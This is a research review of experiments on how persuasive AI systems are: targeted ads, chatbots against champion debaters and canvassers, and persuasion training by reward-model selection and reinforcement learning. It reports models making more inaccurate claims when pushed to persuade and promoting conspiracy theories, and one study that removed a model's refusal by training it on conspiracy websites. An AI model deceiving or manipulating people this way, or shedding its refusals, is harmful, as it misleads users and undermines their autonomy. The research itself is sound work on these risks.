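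MIT News reports that choosing each person's advertisement by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more characteristics, up to four, did not increase the benefit. The benefit differed considerably between the two policies tested and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common type of campaign.

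David Rand, a co-author, points out that campaigns would struggle to do this at scale. A company can see who bought its product and keep adjusting its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns what individual voters think or how they voted.

### Messages personalised by language models

Tappin and colleagues chose from a fixed set of advertisements, whereas a language model can write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 participants. Some people read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. Others read a generic message or one tailored to false details, and a control group read nothing. The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

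| Issue | Tailored to true details | Generic | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, accurately tailored messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the generic message (P = 0.226), and on China and NATO they were significantly less persuasive. Giving GPT-4 more facts did not help either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also reports no evidence that personalised AI messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

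Feedback may explain why targeting helped in one experiment and not in the other. Tappin and colleagues had data on how thousands of people had responded to each advertisement. GPT-4 had no such data and had to predict what would convince, say, a religious Republican in her fifties. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its predictions may have been inaccurate or stereotyped. The experiments also used different issues and formats, so this explanation is tentative. Hackenburg and Margetts say in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not show that AI personalisation can't work. They tested only one model, with one style of prompt, and single messages rather than conversations.

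Matz, Teeny and colleagues had more success in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), which used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals suited to particular personalities or values. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, matching had a significant benefit in 20 of 33 tests. Most of these tests compared matching messages with mismatched ones, which can make tailoring look better than it is, because a mismatch can make a message less persuasive. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to false details were only about half as persuasive as generic ones.

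One of the studies compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Personalising an advertisement for a weekend in Rome raised the amount people said they would pay by $117, but personalising a sneaker advertisement made no significant difference. All of these outcomes were self-reported, and nobody spent any money.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching political advertisements to personality would lead about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 to rate them as persuasive, though people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that pop-up warnings did not eliminate the advantage of targeted messages (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

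Commercial systems often personalise for groups, because writing a new message for every user takes too long. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes a system for search advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The system sorts users into 256 groups and uses a language model to write titles in advance for the most relevant groups. When someone searches, another component chooses one of these titles and can use behavioural data to do so.

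### Field tests of AI-made advertisements

In most field tests, advertisements from AI systems without click training have done about as well as advertisements made by people. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by human-only teams with those made by teams that paired people with GPT-4o. The advertisements ran on X for 20 days and were shown 4.9 million times, with similar click-through rates and costs per click for the two kinds of team. Because both kinds included people, the experiment does not show how well GPT-4o would have done alone.

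Two other studies tested visual advertisements. *AI in disguise* used data from the advertising company Taboola, whose tool generates images for advertisers. In the raw data, advertisements with AI-generated images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made ones, according to MediaPost. This 17% gap is much larger than AdLlama's gain, but it disappeared when the researchers compared advertisements that the same advertiser had run under the same conditions. Netzer (2026) reports in *AI in Disguise* that AI images that did not look AI-generated did get more clicks than human-made ones. The data are from 2023, according to MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones*, and image generators have improved a lot since then.

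The other study, by Lee and colleagues, ran on Google's display network. The Decoder reports that advertisements created entirely by AI had a 19% higher click-through rate, while AI edits to human designs did not help. Labelling advertisements as AI-generated sharply reduced their performance.

In a survey in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants chose between advertisements written by a language model alone and advertisements written by human experts. When both were tailored to personality, participants preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. When both used general persuasion techniques, they preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time. The survey measured preference, and people may not click on the advertisement they prefer.

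None of these tests compared a general-purpose model with one trained on clicks. A platform could make that comparison by repeating the AdLlama experiment with a current general-purpose model in one group and a click-trained model in a second. A third group could use the general-purpose model to write drafts and a click-trained reward model to choose among them. If the third group did as well as the second, the specialist's advantage would come from its click data, which a platform can combine with any new language model.

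## How persuasive are general-purpose chatbots compared with people?

Researchers have often tested general-purpose models in conversation, but rarely on their own in advertising. In typed conversations about policy, models available in late 2025 and early 2026 changed people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models seem to have done this mainly by supplying far more information than a person can type in the same time. Most of the effect had faded several months later.

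### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The best evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text chat, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again afterwards. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

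The AI persuaders were six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers prompted them to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 *Levers* experiments, but did not train them for the task. Developers have since released newer models.

To find strong opponents among ordinary people, the researchers first held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies by vote. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives persuasive effects in percentage points:

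| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

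Weak incentives are unlikely to explain these results. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For each conversation, the debaters and the selected laypeople also earned £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a debater who had 60% of the AI's effect would earn a £9 bonus.

No individual clearly outperformed the AI systems either. In the first two experiments, the best person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Most people held fewer than 30 conversations, so these individual estimates are imprecise. The statistical method also pulls extreme estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's in a standard statistical test, but chance alone would produce about 16.

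The AI systems led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among people who started out opposed to the policy. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for someone at the 75th, whose agreement had less room to increase.

### Why the AI systems did better

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI from both sides. First they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written at any point.

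After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. However, their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead over them was still 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before coaching. (The 4.6 points in the table compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments, while the 6.0 uses only the experiment they took part in.)

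The researchers also slowed the AI down. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. In a separate condition, the AI had to write replies of about the same length as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The models did not follow instructions about length precisely, so the researchers corrected the target each day:

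new target = (goal − share of conversations completed × average length so far) ÷ share still to come

If the goal is an average of 50 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, the new target is (50 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 40 words.

With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The limits also cut the number of claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

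Persuasiveness also rose with claim density across the various groups of people and AI systems. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in effect between these groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write, but the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. By the researchers' figures, the slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, yet it did no better. The limits changed length, speed and claim density at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

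Asking a model to use more facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt from the *Levers* experiments, which asks for more facts. They measured how much each model increased the share of people who took its side. The information prompt made three models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

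### Do the claims have to be true?

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds the role of information reassuring. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what persuaders can get people to believe ultimately depends on what they can reasonably claim about the world.

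That argument works only if people can tell good evidence from bad, and a participant in a 14-minute chat can hardly check 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims, whether or not they were correct. Some of their models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others far less. David Rand, who worked on the *Levers* experiments, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than the truth, but that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

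*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The prompts allowed the models to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and those arguing against the conspiracy were not consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them.

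These experiments give some support to Stafford's view. Large changes in belief were more common when the models argued against a conspiracy theory than when they argued for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. But that protection depends on whoever writes the prompt, or on the developer. GPT-5.2, for example, almost always refused to promote the theories.

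### Donations to charity

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment because people can say they have changed their minds without acting differently. Earlier research had found that a chatbot's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

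Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the model to describe concretely what a donation achieves.

In the revised paper, participants who talked to the AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser (the difference was 10.8 pence in the first version). Participants also rated the AI higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, such as helping people plan how to give, although the prompt had called for only one of them. This could mean that the model used a wide range of techniques, or that people who enjoyed the conversation rated it highly on everything.

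Participants were deciding what to do with fractions of a pound, from a bonus they had only just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the paper overstates this result by describing the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, because decisions about such small sums may not resemble real donations. The experiment does show that the AI's advantage isn't limited to what people say in surveys, but it provides little evidence about how well a chatbot could persuade someone to set up a monthly payment.

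### How long the effects lasted

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after those with canvassers. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

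If the human and AI effects shrank in the same proportion, the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters would have fallen to about 0.7 points by the follow-up. The follow-up was not preregistered, and the people who answered it may differ from those who did not, so its exact figures are less reliable than the original ones.

Even so, 1.9 points is a fairly large effect for one short conversation several months earlier. In the campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the average advertisement shifted people's stated vote by 1.2 points immediately after they saw it. But votes are probably harder to change than policy opinions, and none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

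### Why an earlier meta-analysis found no difference

Six months before the expert experiments appeared, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) had reached a different conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They combined 12 comparisons from seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total, and found no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people.

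Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. The combined estimate was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 would be half a point, and the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters would be a g of about 0.18, well outside that range.

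One likely reason for the discrepancy is the format. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message, so the model could not answer their objections or keep adding information. When Hölbling and colleagues considered format, topic and model together, the models' performance relative to people was better in conversations than in single messages. However, they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for an analysis with this many factors.

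The other likely reason is that the models have improved. The review covered research up to May 2025, and its models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives both reasons for the stronger recent results. But the review does not show that newer models were more persuasive. GPT-3 models did better than GPT-4 models in the combined analysis, though this may well be because there were so few studies.

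The evidence that chatbots have become more persuasive comes from comparing similar experiments over time. Chen and colleagues first found no significant difference between a Claude model and human campaign material. When they repeated the comparison in a nearly identical setting in August 2025, the newer models did better. Weaker human opponents can't explain the AI's new lead, because debating champions should have been harder to beat than the people in most earlier studies.

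### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policies. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade voters to support a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew the chatbots would try to persuade them.

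*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, about two months before the US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions were much larger, at about 10 points. The US effects may have been smaller because Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates.

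In the US experiment, the shifts rarely changed how people planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist at Purdue University who did not work on the study, told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate, but not how they see their own. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

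Waldron reports that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

Lin and colleagues also compared the chatbots with political advertisements. The 3.9-point shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbots changed opinions on legalising psychedelics by about 10 to 14 points, about two to three times the 4.5 points or so that professionally made video advertisements on policy issues typically achieve, according to Smithsonian Magazine. These comparisons are indirect because the figures for advertisements come from earlier experiments with different participants and, in many cases, different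 issues.

Chen and colleagues directly compared chatbots with campaign-style video on one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They randomly assigned participants to watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, talk with one of four chatbots, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbots increased support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the campaign video. All four chatbots had a larger effect than the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

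The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. They instead used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots.

The immigration video also took less of people's time than the conversations did. It achieved two-thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less, whereas a typical conversation on the two issues had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign with a fixed amount of each voter's attention might therefore do better with the video, which also wouldn't require voters to be willing to have a conversation.

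### How far the results extend

The participants in the expert experiments were volunteers who received about £12 an hour to read and reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey, and that the human persuaders were strangers to their audience. Someone who would ignore a stranger's argument about assisted dying might listen to a friend or a family doctor.

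Text may have put the human persuaders at a particular disadvantage. The debaters' pace of 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, much slower than ordinary speech. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, so the debaters could not use prepared answers. They also could not type while waiting for a reply. Since the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed, a spoken debate could be much closer. However, earlier studies found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so speech may not help people much.

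More importantly, none of these experiments tested a general-purpose model against a specialist influence system. They compared chatbots with people or with campaign videos made by people, and every participant in a group saw the same video. An automated advertising system would choose a different one for each viewer. If targeting increased the immigration video's effect by 70%, the largest gain in the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, the effect would rise from 13.5 to about 23 points, slightly more than the chatbots' 20.3. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different issues and measures, but it shows that a chatbot that beats an ordinary advertisement may not beat a system that chooses which advertisement each person sees.

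## Does training a model to persuade beat making it larger?

Persuasion training made open models more persuasive by about as much as giving them 20 or 30 times the computing power would. It did much less for leading commercial models. An ordinary update to GPT-4o improved that model more than persuasion training improved the open models on average.

Most of this evidence comes from the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments are the most direct test of specialisation so far because they randomly assigned people to talk to the same model with or without persuasion training.

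### How the experiments worked

The paper reports that 76,977 UK adults took part between December 2024 and May 2025. Each person chatted with one of 19 models for two to ten turns about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement before and after. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, whether it had information about the participant, and which of eight prompts it followed. Most of the prompts described a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts and evidence.

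Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which conversations did no better than a single basic argument. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

### How much does size help?

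The researchers measured a model's scale by its pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it on text. This is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of tokens it is trained on. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations. The 405-billion-parameter version took about 50 times as many. For commercial models, they had to use outside estimates.

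Larger models have often had better post-training too, so it is hard to tell how much size contributes. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the open models the same training on 100,000 general conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 percentage points to the persuasive effect (plausible range 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including commercial ones, the same increase added 1.59 points.

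The relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase adds the same 1.83 points. At that rate, the 50-fold difference between the two Llama models would correspond to about 3.1 points.

Among the commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable benefit from scale. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with a plausible range of −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be considerably larger. Chen and colleagues compared seven models from four companies and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

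Size seemed to matter even less in earlier work on single messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

### Two ways to train a model to persuade

The researchers tried two methods. In one, they used supervised fine-tuning to make the open models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

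The other was best-of-k selection with a reward model:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o tried to persuade someone, along with that person's opinions before and after.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how much the person's opinion would change.
3. In each new conversation, this reward model chose every reply from at least 12 candidates in the second experiment, and from 20 in the third.

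Selection made the two Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, and there was no sign that combining the two methods added anything beyond the sum of their separate effects. Selection raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A likely reason for the difference is that some conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. A model that imitates those conversations may copy habits that had nothing to do with the result. The reward model also learned from conversations that failed, and it compared several replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

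Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use selection to build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The concern is reasonable, but a version of GPT-4o chose each of the small Llama's replies, so the whole system was much larger than 8 billion parameters. Copying the method would also require tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. The experiments do not show how well a small reward model trained on less data would work.

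### Why did selection help commercial models less?

Selection helped the commercial models much less. Its estimated effect was −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third, for a weighted average of +0.63.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. A simple approximation shows why this matters. If the candidates' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the expected gain from one choice is:

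gain = accuracy of the reward model × spread of the candidates × expected maximum

Accuracy is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the candidates' true persuasiveness, and spread is the standard deviation of that persuasiveness. The expected maximum is how many standard deviations the best of k random draws lies above the mean, on average. It is about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing among 12 candidates gains about 0.5 points if their standard deviation is 1 point, but only about 0.12 points if it is 0.25. Generating 20 candidates instead of 12 increases either gain by only 15%, so it cannot make up for a small spread.

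The candidates also varied less than they could have, because they all followed the same prompt. A reward model that could switch from storytelling to statistics partway through a conversation might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their results a probable lower bound.

Commercial models had not reached the limit of how far people can be persuaded. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. The update may have made the model better at using facts in its arguments, or it may have included more training on users' approval, which would make the newer version partly a hybrid.

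The study's best-known conclusion is that post-training matters more than model scale, as the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiments, writes in *How do AI models persuade?* But "post-training" covers both the reward model and OpenAI's update, and the update added more than five times as much persuasiveness as the reward model did for commercial models. A model can therefore become much more persuasive without anyone training it specifically to persuade.

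The experiments also tested only a mild form of specialisation on commercial models. The researchers could choose among those models' replies but did not change the models' weights. Meta, by contrast, changed its model's weights when it trained AdLlama on clicks. A developer that used reinforcement learning to make its own best model more persuasive might gain much more than 0.63 points.

### How much computing power are the gains worth?

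To compare training with size, we can ask how much extra compute would produce the same gain:

compute multiple = 10^(gain ÷ points per tenfold)

The reward model added 2.32 points to the open models. At 1.83 points per tenfold, the exponent is 2.32 ÷ 1.83 = 1.27, and 10^1.27 is about 18. At the pooled rate of 1.59 points, the same gain is worth about 29 times the compute. For the commercial models, 0.63 points is worth about 2.5 times. The table uses the pooled rate throughout:

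| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, August 2024 to March 2025 | 3.50 | 159 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

The prompt did about as well as the reward model and required almost no resources. It gained an average of 2.29 points across models compared with simply telling the model to be persuasive, but Chen and colleagues found that the same prompt can make some models less persuasive.

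These conversions are rough. Given the plausible range for the effect of scale on the open models alone, the reward model's gain could match anywhere from an 11-fold to a 43-fold increase in compute. The figures for commercial models are even less reliable. At their own estimated rate of 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 0.63 points would match a more than 90-fold increase, rather than a 2.5-fold one. The calculation also assumes that a trend across past models will continue for larger ones.

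A developer pays for pre-training once, though a larger model also costs more to run. Selection adds to the cost of every message, because the model must generate a dozen or more replies for each one sent and a reward model must score them.

### Personalisation in conversation

The researchers personalised conversations through the prompt, the training data or the reward model. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point. The average condition shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by only about 5%.

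*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on personalisation as mixed. In one frequently cited experiment with 900 participants, GPT-4 used people's personal details when debating them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that this increased the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human debater who had no such details. That comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because both the debater and the information available differed.

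Personalisation may add little in a conversation because participants say what they care about anyway. A model can respond to someone's worry about rent without data on their age or income. An advertisement can't be adjusted in response to what the reader says, so targeting data could matter more there.

### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

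The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. The share was 12.5 points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for its predecessor. Prompting that version to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy further, from 78% with the other prompts to 62%.

Inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests, as David Rand did, that the models may have run out of reliable facts. Unlike selection, imitation increased accuracy (by 4.9 points) but had no clear effect on persuasion.

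Among models with the same post-training, by contrast, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. A developer that wants a more persuasive model without more false claims might therefore prefer a larger one, though size did not guarantee accuracy among the commercial models. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, roughly the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

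Telling models to be accurate makes them worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but it does not stop them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model with this instruction kept 64% of its effect in the conversations where it tried to promote the conspiracy. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. We also can't rely on listeners to notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true positions were more persuasive than false ones only in some circumstances, and that this advantage was smaller for language models than for people.

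### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a system could be if it combined the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They trained a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of each combination in their experiments, picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, and measured their actual effect.

These conversations shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.1 factual claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with one in the average condition.

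The 15.9 points come from 500 conversations held under a mixture of conditions, so they are not the effect of one finished system, and we can't tell how much of the shift came from persuasion training. More recent general-purpose models have come fairly close with prompting alone. In the 2026 comparison with expert humans, they shifted opinions by about 13 points, though on different issues and in longer conversations.

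### Would the same training change what people do?

A reward model that predicts changes of opinion may be a poor guide to changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

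Different versions did best at changing opinions and at getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In the second experiment, the prompt telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It still increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

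The *Levers* reward model might therefore be of little use to a campaign that wants signatures or donations. The campaign would probably need a new reward model trained on those outcomes. That model may offer smaller gains, since all eight strategies increased signing by fairly similar amounts.

### Imitation in a later experiment

Unlike the *Levers* researchers, Dalmiere and colleagues found that imitation helped. They had 835 US adults read personalised texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny and whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states. Most of the texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at successive stages of training. A control group read neutral texts, and another group read texts by GPT-4.

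The researchers started with a version of Llama altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of arguments for the same claim so that it becomes more likely to produce the more persuasive one.

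Imitation increased the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation then raised it only to 0.185, which was not a significant improvement. Both stages used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn from preference optimisation.

The different starting points may explain why imitation worked here. The *Levers* models had already learned from 100,000 general examples how to hold a conversation, whereas this one had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. Imitating competent arguments could well help a model that writes poorly more than one that writes well. The experiments also differed in format, as one used texts and the other used conversations.

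GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than the neutral ones, but this is weak evidence that a small specialist can beat a larger general-purpose model. When the researchers allowed for participants' initial attitudes, they estimated that GPT-4 did better than the neutral text at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement. GPT-4's messages had also shifted opinions by several points in the earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. The study was not preregistered, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

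### Reinforcement learning with simulated audiences

Reinforcement learning could increase a model's persuasiveness more than selection does, because it changes how the model writes. But it needs a great many conversations, and paying people to take part is expensive, so researchers have mostly trained persuasive models in conversations with other language models.

Cheng and You (2025) based the training in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. For example, suppose 30% of a firm's products are good, and customers buy a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the firm reveals which products are good, it sells 30% of its products. If it instead commits to recommending every good product and three-sevenths of the bad ones, it recommends 60%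 of its products. Half of those are good, so customers who know the policy will still buy every recommended product.

In Cheng and You's version, one language model argues for a claim and another reports its position on a seven-point scale. The persuader receives a reward when the listener moves towards the claim. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama in this way and compared it with larger models that had no such training. The table shows the average shift after three rounds, with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener:

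| Persuader | Shift on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 |

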